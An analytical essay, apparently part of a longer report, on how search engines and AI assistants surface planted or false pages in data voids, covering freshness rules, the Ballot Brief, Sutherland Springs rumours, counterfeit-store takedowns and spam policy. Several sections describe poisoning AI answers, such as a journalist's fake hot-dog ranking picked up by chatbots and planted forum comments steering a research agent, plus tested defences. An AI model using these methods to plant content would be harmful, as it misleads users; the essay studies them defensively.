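Every AI service except ChatGPT cites less popular sites than Google does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the same is true in comparison with search engines generally, but the typical site cited by Perplexity or AI Mode was more popular than the typical site in Bing's results. The choice of product seems to matter more than whether it uses a language model.

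Gemini's place near the bottom is odd, because it favoured the established site more clearly than the other assistants did in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. Different versions of the model may explain this, or popularity may be a poor proxy for whatever Google measures, since a small museum can have few visitors and an excellent reputation.

The last column is somewhat reassuring about malware and phishing, but not about falsehoods, since the page about the Singapore Airshow would have passed. Even for malicious sites, the evidence is mixed. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, warn that AI search engines quote malicious content and cite malicious websites. Chen (2026) credits these engines with some resistance to search spam (black-hat optimisation) in the title of *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*,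 but also reported security problems to the major vendors.

Resistance to black-hat methods helps on popular subjects, but the seller of Ulvexa doesn't need such methods and can follow every rule in Google's guide.

All of Zhang and colleagues' results come from popular queries with many suitable sites. Search engines and assistants may well return more of the same sources in a data void, because there are so few to choose from. If only one page mentions a term and both systems have indexed it, both will probably return it. High overlap in a void would therefore be a sign that neither system had any protection.

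### Chatbots, summaries and ordinary links

Comparing sources does not show whether the answers are better or worse. NPR, the American public radio network, tested this with NewsGuard in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, for example, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. The researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and collected the AI summaries that three of the engines displayed.

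The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of cases. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7 percent) failed completely, compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15 percent). The AI summaries failed more often than the ordinary links.

Failure meant different things for chatbots and search results. A chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged the story. Roughly 30 muddled answers neither failed completely nor counted as debunking. Meta AI, for instance, presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a magazine report and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. One link with some background on the subject was enough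 to prevent a failure, even if the searcher would never have clicked on it.

It is hard to say which side this favours. Counting the muddled answers as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about 25 percent, worse than the search engines' 15. Requiring the first link to be accurate would presumably raise the search engines' rate as well. The difference between 7 and 15 percent would be unlikely to arise by chance if the questions were unrelated, but they covered only 15 stories. One of the four search engines was the Russian engine Yandex, which may have accounted for more than its share of the 18 failures.

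Despite these problems, the test provides evidence about inheritance that Zhang and colleagues' study can't. NPR checked how often each kind of service linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media, and found that the AI answers mostly did so at similar rates to search engines. If the chatbots had done better because they inherited a good ranking or improved on it, we would expect them to have fewer such links. It seems more likely that they received similar material and handled it better. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. It made this judgement about the source while reading results the search engine had already returned.

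The search engines' AI summaries support the same conclusion. Appearing directly above the ranked links clearly wasn't enough to make them reliable, though they should have inherited more from the ranking than any other AI tool. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed, even though Microsoft says its AI answers are grounded in search results. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. There were only 62 summaries altogether, so the comparison between engines is rough.

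State-aligned media appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have misled the model, or some stories may have been harder to debunk because they had few good sources.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and not representative of normal use. That objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users see propaganda, but rare questions are the right ones for judging defences in data voids. NPR's questions may even have been too easy for that. Several of the stories concerned major news events, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked every one, though some of the fact-checks may not have been public. A chatbot can check a false story about a famous monastery against what it knows about the war, but it couldn't do that with Ulvexa.

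### The Ballot Brief

During the 2026 US midterm campaign, AI assistants came to heavily cite The Ballot Brief, an obscure site that profiles candidates and officeholders. In *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, Werdmuller (2026) writes that the site is the work of one person, Ben Torres Ezrick, a former chief marketing officer of the video service Rumble, who built it with AI to influence chatbots' answers. Werdmuller is commenting on a Washington Post investigation published on October 30, 2026.

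When the Post asked questions about the election, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, as one would expect if it had inherited a ranking based on sources' standing. In the Post's second round of tests, Claude frequently linked to the Ballot Brief as well.

The site contained many mistakes. It credited Jon Husted, a senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. It merged two California candidates called Robert Garcia into one and listed several House members with the wrong committee jobs. These mistakes look more like careless automation than propaganda. They don't show a rightward slant, though Werdmuller worries about one because of Torres Ezrick's background.

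Elections are heavily covered, so they are not a data void as a whole. The site could still succeed because most voters ask about one candidate for one seat, and there are thousands of those. Newspapers may have published dozens of articles about a candidate without listing the candidate's committee posts on one page. Software can produce a page for every name on the ballot, and each page is then highly relevant to its own narrow query. In the toy formula, a site with a standing of 0.1 beats a respected newspaper with a standing of 0.9 whenever its page is more than nine times as relevant. This rarely happens on a broad question but could easily happen on a narrow one.

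The Post's percentages don't show whether Copilot inherited the mistake from Bing's ranking or made it when selecting sources itself. That depends on how high Bing ranked the Ballot Brief for the same questions. Copilot Search cited the least popular sites of any service in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, and Bing's summaries did worst in NPR's. The three findings, including the Post's, cover different Microsoft products at different times and aren't proof, but they suggest that source ranking has less influence on Microsoft's AI answers than on Google's.

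### Borrowed standing

Attackers who can't earn standing in search rankings can rent, buy or steal it, and search engines have struggled with this for as long as they have ranked sites. The attackers behind the pharmacy redirects stole it by hacking other people's sites. In an earlier paper on the same trade, *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin found more than 7,000 infected sites, which made up about a third of the search results they collected. The owners often didn't know their sites were infected. The median time before an infected site was clean or had dropped out of the results fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in late 2013, but the attackers compensated by hacking more sites.

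Some attackers can use an established site without breaking into it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Into the Dark* that spammers had abused the internal search functions of 10,209 popular websites to get promotional material into search engines. Other attackers buy an old site after its owners lose interest. Bevendorff and colleagues found that several spam sites, including distrotest.net and socialmoms.com, had probably been sold or hijacked. These sites were typically legitimate at first, then suddenly switched to mass-produced product lists while their old links still pointed to them.

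Borrowing a site's reputation is harder to object to when it is legal. During Bevendorff and colleagues' study, magazines were the most common kind of site to enter Google's top results for product reviews. Many magazines test products properly, but the researchers also found that running a separate section of low-quality reviews on a well-known site was a successful business model, because the section benefits from a reputation that other journalists earned.

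Only some of this transfers to AI assistants. A redirect does little against an assistant that only reads the page, because the false claim has to be in the text, but the redirect can still catch a user who clicks on the citation. Material hosted on the borrowed site itself works against both search engines and assistants. Liu and colleagues' posts on often-cited platforms were a mild example.

Borrowed standing does the most damage to the minimum score, which looked like the best remedy for data voids. If the planted page is on an old site with a standing of 0.7, its score rises from 0.095 to 0.67. It now clears the minimum of 0.2, while the village website, at 0.14, stays hidden. The minimum would stop only manipulators who couldn't afford a place on an established site, along with honest people who never thought they needed one. Search engines can reduce the problem by judging each section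 of a site on its own record, but then every honest new section also starts with no standing.

Language models may also have made it easier to exploit a publication's reputation. The false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France came from a video that impersonated the magazine Le Point, and pro-Russian websites spread it. Meta AI wrongly told the user that Le Point had published the story, because the magazine's name was in its source material. A system that counts links to the magazine's real web address wouldn't have given the video any of the magazine's standing.

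## Freshness rules and breaking news

Ranking by links and past clicks favours old pages, because new ones haven't had time to collect either. When Google launched Google Finance, its own search engine couldn't find the site because it was too new, according to *The Man Behind Google's Ranking Algorithm*, Slashdot user nbauman's summary of a New York Times interview with Amit Singhal, who was in charge of ranking. Search engines therefore have freshness rules, which raise recent pages for queries that seem to need them. Because the rules credit a page for being new when it has no other record, a planted page can benefit as easily as a news report.

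### How an engine detects that a query needs recent pages

*Google Keeps Tweaking Its Search Engine* (Hansell, 2007) describes a meeting where Singhal told colleagues that showing more new pages for every query makes the results worse much of the time. Singhal's team had built a model called "query deserves freshness" to determine when people want something new. It treats a topic as hot if news sites and blogs are writing about it, or if Google's own stream of searches indicates that it is. Singhal thought the searches were the better sign, according to an extract in Search Engine Roundtable's *New York Times on Google "Tweaking Its Search Engine"*. Singhal also said that in a New York blackout, Google gets the first queries within two seconds, while the first articles take 15 minutes.

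A Google patent, *Freshness-based ranking*, describes one way to adjust rankings for freshness. The engine gives each page an ordinary score, then multiplies it by a number that depends on the page's age and on how strongly the query calls for recent pages. When the query does call for them, the multiplier raises the scores of new pages and may lower those of old ones. To judge the query, the engine can look at recent searches, mentions on news sites, blogs and social networks, and clicks on news results. It uses the largest of these measurements, so a big enough jump in any one could trigger the boost for new pages. The patent has since expired and doesn't show what Google uses. But in a system like this, a large priming campaign would look much like news, and the engine would favour new pages.

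In Google's *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011), Singhal announced a change that affected at least one result in about 35 percent of searches and made a noticeable difference in 6 to 10 percent. Searches on hot topics would return pages only minutes old. The change also covered regular events and subjects that change often, so someone searching for "olympics" would get the next Games rather than those of 1900.

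The toy formula for source ranking, relevance times standing, shows how a freshness rule can both help and harm. Suppose a violent event makes a small town famous, and the engine doubles the scores of new pages and halves those of old ones (these numbers are also invented).

| Page | Relevance | Standing | Score without freshness | Score with freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old encyclopedia entry on the town | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
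| Rumour, three hours old | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Newspaper report, one hour old | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.44 |

The freshness rule ranks the rumour highest during the first two hours, and after three hours it ranks the newspaper far above the stale entry.

### Sutherland Springs

On Sunday, November 5, 2017, a gunman murdered 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Hardly anyone had searched for the town before. Golebiewski and boyd describe how people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link first the town and then the gunman, Devin Patrick Kelley, with "Antifa", the militant anti-fascist movement. They knew that, with little good material on either name, their posts could rank highly in the first hours. They also wanted journalists to waste time investigating the claim.

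People with bigger audiences soon helped spread the rumour. The broadcaster Alex Jones called Kelley an "Antifa killer", according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How A False Conspiracy Theory About The Texas Shooter Being Antifa Went Viral*. On the day of the murders, a website published a story that Kelley had wanted to start a "communist revolution". Gillin (2017) debunked it a day later in *Fake news*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

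By Monday morning, a Google search for Kelley's name brought up a row of mostly false tweets, below the news stories but above the ordinary results (The Register, *Google, Twitter gleefully spew Texas shooter fake news into netizens' eyes*, 2017). In a statement reproduced by Search Engine Land, Google said that its algorithms had ranked the tweets, which were "changing second by second". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported that Google was also suggesting "Devin Kelley Antifa" to people who typed the name. One of the top links led to a video claiming proof, on a YouTube channel with three videos and 363 subscribers. Such suggestions are based on other people's searches, so each search for the rumour made Google a little more likely to suggest it to someone else.

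Golebiewski and boyd write that Newsweek picked up the rumour within hours, in an article headed "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". The headline was too long for search results, which cut it off after "Murders" and so turned a report about a rumour into a statement that the rumour was true. Search engines give news sites more weight than tweets, so the article also made the association between antifa and the murders more prominent. Ranking by source did not help, because the misleading words came from an established magazine.

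VICE and the fact-checking site Snopes eventually published corrections. EC and colleagues found that the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the rumour only hours or days after searches had died down, though the San Antonio Express and a few blogs were much quicker. By Monday, investigators had concluded that the murders appeared to stem from a domestic situation.

The ordinary freshness rule was probably only partly responsible, since the tweets appeared in a separate box for live conversation. Newsrooms' caution also left a gap. Reporters told EC and colleagues that a breaking-news team may publish something within about 20 minutes but holds back names and other details until the authorities confirm them. Early searchers could therefore have found reliable pages reporting the shooting, but probably none saying who did it or why. Even when a freshness rule finds the newest newspaper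 report, a rumour may be the only page that answers the question.

### Trending terms as a business

Other people exploited breaking news for money. *Fashion Crimes* (Moore, Leontiadis and Christin, 2011) studied websites that people fill with whatever is trending to show advertisements. One of them, eworldpost.com, appeared in the search results for 549 trending terms. A screenshot of the site shows only eight words of the article among the advertisements.

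From July 2010 to April 2011, the researchers collected Google's list of the 20 hottest searches every hour. They searched for each term on Google and Yahoo, whose results were by then the same as Bing's, every four hours until three days after the term left the list. A classifier trained on hand-checked examples picked out the ad-filled sites, mostly by their many outside links and few internal ones. The researchers found 629 of these sites, and at least one appeared in the results for 77 percent of the terms.

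Obscure terms were the most likely to return harmful or ad-filled sites. Ad-filled sites appeared for 60 percent of terms that never reached 1,000 searches a day, compared with 17 percent of those that peaked above 100,000. For sites carrying malicious software, the figures were 38 and 6 percent. Moore and colleagues suggest that the more valuable terms attract stronger competition from legitimate pages. Google's blocklist of dangerous sites was also slower to cover new subjects. At any given moment, it had missed 34 percent of the infected results for trending terms, but only 7 percent of those for terms that were popular all year.

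In February 2011 Google demoted low-quality sites, the same change that made little lasting difference to the pharmacy redirects. It worked much better here.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-filled sites among Google's top ten results | 3.1% | 0.47% |
| Ad-filled sites among Yahoo's top ten results | 2.0% | 0.56% |
| Estimated monthly visits from both engines | 4.67 million | 3.24 million |
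| Estimated monthly revenue | $106,000 | $74,000 |

The difference probably arose because the pharmacy gangs used hacked sites with good reputations, while the ad-filled sites had no such reputation. Visits from Google to the ad-filled sites fell by only 47 percent, though their share of its top ten results fell by 85 percent. The sites that remained must have ranked higher or appeared for more popular terms. The decline on Yahoo is harder to explain, since Google's change had no direct effect there, and it suggests that something else was also hurting these sites. The "after" figures cover only about six weeks, and the revenue figures are estimates from a model of clicks and advertising prices, not recorded earnings.

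AI assistants may damage this business more than any ranking change, because an assistant can read the page without anyone seeing the advertisements. Losing advertising revenue won't discourage someone who wants people to believe a rumour and doesn't need them to visit the page.

### Extra weight for established sources

After Sutherland Springs, Google changed how it ranks results in emergencies. *Elevating quality journalism on the open web* (Google, 2018) said that during a crisis or breaking news the company now put more emphasis on authoritative results "over factors like freshness or relevancy", at first only in the United States. Google later described much the same policy in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, told Search Engine Journal that removing individual pages wouldn't solve the problem and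 that Google preferred to fix whatever made its algorithms show them.

In the toy formula, squaring each site's standing cuts the rumour's score from 0.18 to 0.018, while the encyclopedia entry gets 0.12 and the newspaper 1.30. The rumour no longer comes first at any stage. But an honest witness's post on a new blog would have the same relevance, standing and freshness as the rumour, so its score would fall just as far, while Newsweek's headline would do as well as before.

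The engine also has to detect that news is breaking. Google's *Our latest investments in information quality in Search and News*, from 2020, says that its systems once took up to 40 minutes to do this but now took only a few. A newsroom may need 20 minutes to publish its first short article, so the engine can start giving reliable sources extra weight before any of them has reported the event. Until one does, the rule can at best show a trustworthy page that doesn't answer the question. Google also said it had improved its systems for withholding search suggestions that may not lead to reliable content, which should make a repeat of "Devin Kelley Antifa" less likely.

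These are Google's own descriptions, and they don't include a measurement of how much less misinformation people saw. They do show that Google concluded its freshness rules needed a counterweight.

### Do language models prefer recent pages?

AI assistants tend to cite newer pages than Google shows. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google and three assistants 100 queries asking for rankings of consumer electronics and 100 asking for rankings of cars. The median page from Google was 130 days old for electronics and 493 for cars. The assistants' medians ranged from 62 to 90 days for electronics and from 148 to 217 for cars. The comparison leaves out pages without a usable date, including more than half of Google's pages about cars. It also can't show whether the assistants cited newer pages because of the search index, their rewritten queries or the models' own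 choices.

An experiment with invented dates comes closer to isolating how the model itself responds to dates. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance to a question. They then added a false publication date to the start of each passage, from 1926 for the one in first place to 2025 for the one in last, left the rest of the text unchanged, and had each model rank the passages again. For every model, the average date in the top ten became newer, by between 0.8 and 4.8 years, and some passages moved dozens of places.

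The effect is smaller than it sounds, because each year corresponds to one place in the first ranking. Even with the most susceptible model, the passages in the new top ten had an average original rank of about 10, compared with 5.5 for the original top ten. The design may also exaggerate the effect, because the original top ten had the oldest dates, so replacing any of those passages would have made the top ten newer on average.

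In a second test, Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, then added a 1980 date to the one a model preferred and a 2025 date to the other. The models switched to the newer-dated passage in 9 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the model. Adding any text may have caused some of those switches, and giving both passages the same date would have tested for that. Larger models generally switched less often, and all seven models are now old, so current assistants may be less easily swayed. The preference for newer dates seems real but modest.

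Guerra and colleagues' experiment suggests that freshness matters even less in a data void. Breaking-news pages did best in the experiment, but asking the assistants for newer discussions hardly helped the planted pages. A preference for new pages makes little difference when there are almost no old ones to choose from.

### A recent page or a recent date

The models in Fang and colleagues' experiment had no way to check the dates. If a passage headed "Published on 2025/01/01" mentions nothing after 2019, a model can use that as a clue that the date may be wrong. Without such a clue, it has only the date the publisher supplied. Website owners have long exploited this with search engines by fixing a typo or changing the layout of an old page to give it a new "last updated" date.

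A search engine is better placed than an assistant to catch pages that only look recently updated. If its crawler fetched a page two years ago, it can compare that copy with the current one and ignore a change of one comma. An assistant could have the same protection if the engine passed along the date it first found the page and the date of the last substantial change. A page the crawler has never seen is harder to judge, because it may be new or the crawler may have missed it earlier.

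Better dates would help most with outdated terms, where manipulators exploit search engines' dependence on freshness, as Golebiewski and boyd point out. When everyone else has stopped using a term, one page with a recent date can look like the only current source. But in breaking news the false page usually is new, and the rumours about Kelley would have passed any check of their dates.

### AI summaries of fast-moving news

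Google says it holds back AI Overviews on rapidly evolving topics. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, and a summary appeared for 13.7 percent of them, compared with 7.5 percent for politics. The rate rose to 32.1 percent on the day of the Artemis II moon launch, so a surge of public interest isn't enough to make Google hold back. The launch was a scheduled event with plenty of good coverage, so the figure may be a poor guide to what happens after a shooting.

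When the summaries did appear, they cited more credible sites than the first page of results, with an average score of 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would be expected if the extra weight for established sources carried over, or if the summaries had an even stricter rule of their own. But the ratings covered only 60 percent of the links cited in the summaries and 49 percent of those on the results page. They also apply to whole sites, so Newsweek's headline about Antifa would have received Newsweek's usual score.

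Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the fake video's claims about James Talarico in October 2026, and neither a cautious trigger nor credible sources prevented it. Query rewriting may be one weak point. An engine that recognises a crisis partly by a jump in searches for the same words may miss one when an assistant sends it a newly composed query that nobody else has typed. The engine might then never give established sources extra weight. Engines that group queries by meaning should be less exposed, but no one seems to have tested this.

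In 2017, the search results page cut "According to Far-Right Media" from a headline for lack of space. A model that reads the whole headline can keep that attribution, but it can just as easily drop it when it condenses several articles into a sentence.

### The cost of waiting

An assistant could avoid most early rumours by refusing to use any page less than a day old. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, that rule would have given investigators time to report that the murders seemed to have a domestic cause, but it would also have kept the assistant from telling people about the shooting for the first day.

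How long to wait depends on what is at stake. Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true, and passing it on does an amount of good *B* if it is true and an amount of harm *H* if it is false. Passing it on is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). If a false claim about a murderer's politics does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the assistant should be more than 80 percent sure. If a volunteer fire brigade posts a warning to leave town, and heeding a true warning does nine times as much good as an unnecessary drive does harm, anything above 10 percent is enough.

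A rule that gives established sources extra weight throughout a crisis would bury the fire brigade's new page along with the rumour, because both would have the same low standing. Newsrooms handle this better by deciding on each detail separately. They can report a shooting at once and name the gunman when the police confirm who it was. An assistant could do the same, but only if it can tell which details its sources have confirmed.

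Waiting also works only if someone is investigating the truth, as reporters and police were in Sutherland Springs. EC and colleagues argue that the greatest harm may come from voids that attract little attention for years, as "crisis actor" did between 2012 and 2018. A parent who waits a week before asking about Ulvexa will probably still get the seller's page.

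## Manual intervention: removals, penalties and spam policies

If an employee of a search company came across the Ulvexa page, they could look for trials of the supplement, find none and remove the page from the index that afternoon, without waiting for better sources to appear. Ranking rules can't check the claim this way, because they go by a page's links, site and age. But someone has to notice the page first, and the seller can always publish another one.

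### Four ways to intervene

Staff can remove a single page from the index. Google does this whenever it identifies child sexual abuse material, and also after court orders and valid copyright complaints.

Search engines can also penalise all or part of a site, which lowers its pages in the results or removes them. When a penalty follows a human review, Google calls it a manual action and notifies the site's owner. Removals can also lead to a penalty, because Google can demote a site's other pages if it receives many valid copyright complaints about the site.

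A lighter option is to leave the page in the results but block a feature, such as search suggestions or the AI summary, for a particular query. A company can also bar certain sources from a feature. Zhang and Cui (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, explain that Google includes Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search results but doesn't let AI Overviews refer to them. That rule isn't about reliability, but it shows that Google can hold AI answers to a stricter standard than links.

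Finally, the company can change a general rule after a bad case is discovered. In the 2000s, pranksters linked to George W. Bush's biography with the words "miserable failure" until Google returned the biography for that phrase. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop these "Google bombs", according to Fortune (2024). A general fix would be very useful for data voids because it can protect queries that nobody has reported. But it needs a pattern that bad pages share and good pages don't. Google bombs had such a pattern in their links, while a single planted page like the one about the Singapore Airshow has hardly any pattern to detect.

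### Fake handbags

The best measurements of how well these interventions work come from research on the trade in counterfeit luxury goods. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues recorded Google's top 100 results daily from November 2013 to July 2014 for 1,600 search terms that counterfeiters targeted, such as "cheap louis vuitton". They found more than 2.7 million results that led to 7,484 counterfeit stores through about 27,000 intermediate sites, most of them hacked.

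The researchers also estimated sales from the stores' order numbers, which were consecutive. They started an order, noted its number, and started another a week later. The difference between the two numbers showed how many orders had been started in between. This overstates sales, because some customers would have backed out before paying.

Orders tended to rise and fall with the number of search results that led to a store. The largest campaign lost most of its results in mid-December 2013. Its orders soon slowed, and its stores stopped processing purchases. A successful demotion would look like this, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the sites, Google's warning labels had put customers off, or the sellers had stopped promoting the sites.

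Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014 but hundreds further down, and its orders stayed high. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Google would have had to push the sites out of the top 100 to reduce them. Customers may also have arrived through search terms that the researchers weren't watching. The researchers had seen only 83 of the 174 sites sending customers to one fake Chanel store, which had left its visitor records open to the public.

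They could measure two other interventions more directly.

| | "This site may be hacked" label | Seizure of a store's web address |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Google | Brands, through the courts |
| Reach | 2.5% of the counterfeit results | 3.9% of the stores |
| Average delay | 13 to 32 days | 48 to 68 days |
| What happened next | People could still click on the result | 64% of the seized stores moved to a new address, on average within 7 or 15 days depending on the firm handling the seizure |

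Google may have been somewhat quicker than the table suggests, since almost half of the labelled sites already had their label when the researchers first saw them. The low coverage is a bigger problem. Google typically labelled only a site's home page, but the counterfeiters' pages were often elsewhere on the site. Extending every label to the whole site would have raised coverage to only 3.7 percent.

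Seizing a web address could also cost 50 to 100 times as much as registering a new one, which took only a few dollars. When a brand seized the address of a fake Abercrombie store, the sellers were sending customers to a new address within 24 hours. A fake Chanel store had already moved when the brand seized its first address. Brands later seized 81 of the 187 replacement stores.

Replacing a page in a data void would be even easier, because the seller of Ulvexa needs only one page, whereas the counterfeiters needed thousands of sites to compete for popular terms. Penalising an established site should still hinder a manipulator, since Guerra and colleagues' planted pages reached more answers from an established site than from new ones.

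Golebiewski and boyd raise the more basic objection that removing a page leaves the void open for another page to fill. When Google removes a counterfeit store from the results for "cheap louis vuitton", a legitimate shop may take its place, but when it removes the only page about Ulvexa, the next result will be either irrelevant or another planted page. A manipulator can also switch to a new phrase, as white nationalists did after journalists began writing about "black on white crime".

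Removal can still be worthwhile if it comes while people are searching. Removal after two to four weeks would be too late for a rumour about a shooting, because most searches happen in the first days. It would still prevent most of the harm from a supplement that someone intends to sell for years, provided staff kept watching for replacements.

### The hot-dog champion

The best-known case of AI companies responding to a planted page began in February 2026, when the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a joke page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that doesn't exist. Practically nobody searches for this subject, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Within 24 hours, Gemini, Google's AI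 Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Claude wasn't, though it may just have been slower to find the page.

Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, that the companies had said they knew about the problem and were working on it. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that Google also described its AI Overviews as "99% spam-free". An average over all queries could be that high even if every answer about a rare term were spam.

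When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed imaginary champions. After further prompting, it identified Germain's claim as fake and linked to his page and several follow-ups.

Germain's own BBC article may have closed the data void without any intervention by the companies, because it gave the assistants a reliable page on a subject that had none. OpenAI, at least, evidently hadn't removed the original page from what ChatGPT could find, since ChatGPT linked to it.

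Germain had also written a second joke page, about the traffic police who were best at Hula-Hooping, all of them invented. The host of the Scientific American interview googled the subject during the recording, and the AI Overview described how Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland used hoops to direct traffic. Google already knew about Germain's experiment by then, but whatever had corrected the answer about hot dogs had worked for that subject only. Evidently Google hadn't barred his whole site from AI Overviews or found a general rule that caught pages of this kind.

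Publicity about the false claim may have corrected some AI answers but reinforced others. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title from Germain with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named him as champion. Germain thought his BBC article and other people's posts had given his claim more weight, even though the article said it was false.

Search experts told Germain that tricks this basic no longer fooled search engines. That may be true for popular queries, but an ordinary search for hot-dog-eating journalists would probably have brought up his page too, because there were no other pages on the subject. The reader would then have seen that the list was on a journalist's personal website and ranked that same journalist first.

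### Spam rules for AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google widened the definition of spam in its published policies to include attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine. Google said it did this to make clear that the policies apply to all of Google Search (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, 2026). PPC Land (2026) notes that the change added no new rules. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says it was already enforcing the policies. If so, they were already in force in February and didn't stop Germain.

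The policies probably cover the seller of Ulvexa. They forbid fraud, which includes drawing people to a site by intentionally displaying false information about a business or service, and Google reserves the right to act against practices it hasn't listed. But software can look for most of the listed practices, such as hidden text, repeated keywords, bought links and pages that show crawlers one thing and visitors another. A single well-written page can make a false claim without using any of them, so Google has no obvious way to find such a page, though it has the authority to act on it.

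The wording also refers only to AI responses in Google Search, so it doesn't clearly apply to the separate Gemini app, which had copied Germain's ranking almost word for word.

Google enforces most of its spam policies with software, which it revises in spam updates. According to Google's status log, the August 2025 update took more than 26 days to roll out, the March 2026 update took less than 20 hours, and the *August 2026 spam update* (2026) took under three days. These times cover only the rollout of a finished change, not the time Google took to recognise the spam.

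Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Google had released four spam updates in 2026 by early October. Google staff attribute the increase in updates to the amount of new material on the web and say they now use AI to help catch spam, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*.

The clearest evidence that Google's efforts have affected AI answers concerns "best of" lists in which a company ranks its own product first, the kind of list Germain's page parodied. Several software companies that relied heavily on such lists lost 30 to 50 percent of their visibility in January 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional ‘best of’ listicles*. Lily Ray, the search consultant whose tip had prompted Germain's experiment, did the research.

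Ray then collected AI Overviews for 100 queries about the best business software of various kinds, on three dates between April and June. Citations of self-ranking lists fell by 38 percent. When an answer cited one, 83 percent of the time it did not recommend the company that wrote the list. Ray points out in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that such a list can end up promoting the company's competitors, because the answer may recommend the other products on it.

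Ray advises companies that Google has demoted, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her data also ended in June, too early to show any effect of the August update. Another analysis, by the search consultant Kevin Indig, found slightly fewer lists in the top places after January, but lists by companies that sell the products gained traffic, PPC Land reports. Google seems to have acted against some of these lists, but it isn't clear which ones.

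Even if Ray's figures are right, they probably wouldn't apply to a data void. A model that gives little weight to a software company's praise of itself can still recommend one of the ten competitors on the same page, but the page about Ulvexa mentions only Ulvexa, so it offers no alternative.

### Planted comments on honest pages

A search company's tools are even less suitable for false material in a comment on a genuine page. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech simulated adding promotional sentences to forum threads. After a draft of their paper became public, the moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that people were already trying this in their community, and changed how they moderated posts.

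The researchers then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements. The planted text, promoting a nonexistent compound, reached the research agent for 99 of the questions. The agent's reports mentioned the compound for 46 of those, or 10 percent of all 460.

Google could remove the whole thread, but it would lose the honest comments too, and penalising Reddit would do far more damage. Only Reddit and its moderators can delete a single comment. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long planted comments survive moderation, which surely varies. On the Chinese Wikipedia, one editor's hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade.

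The researchers did look at three defences that an AI company could use on its own. The first was to block eight sites that publish users' posts. This keeps out comments planted on those sites, but it also excludes people's genuine experience. The researchers argue that blocking makes the reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The agent also read about 10 pages per question instead of 12 or 13. They suspect that the scores, which another language model assigned, missed much of what readers would lose. They may be right, but their case against blocking then relies more on judgement than on their data.

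The second defence was to screen each text before the agent uses it. A statistical filter that looks for unnatural language failed because the planted text was more fluent than real people's posts, so the filter would have removed the real ones. Asking a language model to check every text would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61 percent, or by 7 to 11 percent if it checked only users' posts. The researchers estimated these increases but didn't report how many planted texts the check would catch, so it may still be worth the money.

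The third was to look for something odd in the finished report. A poisoned report was very similar to the clean report on the same question, more similar than clean reports on different questions about the same topic were to each other. That is to be expected, since the attack changes only a sentence or so, but it means a reviewer reading the report is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

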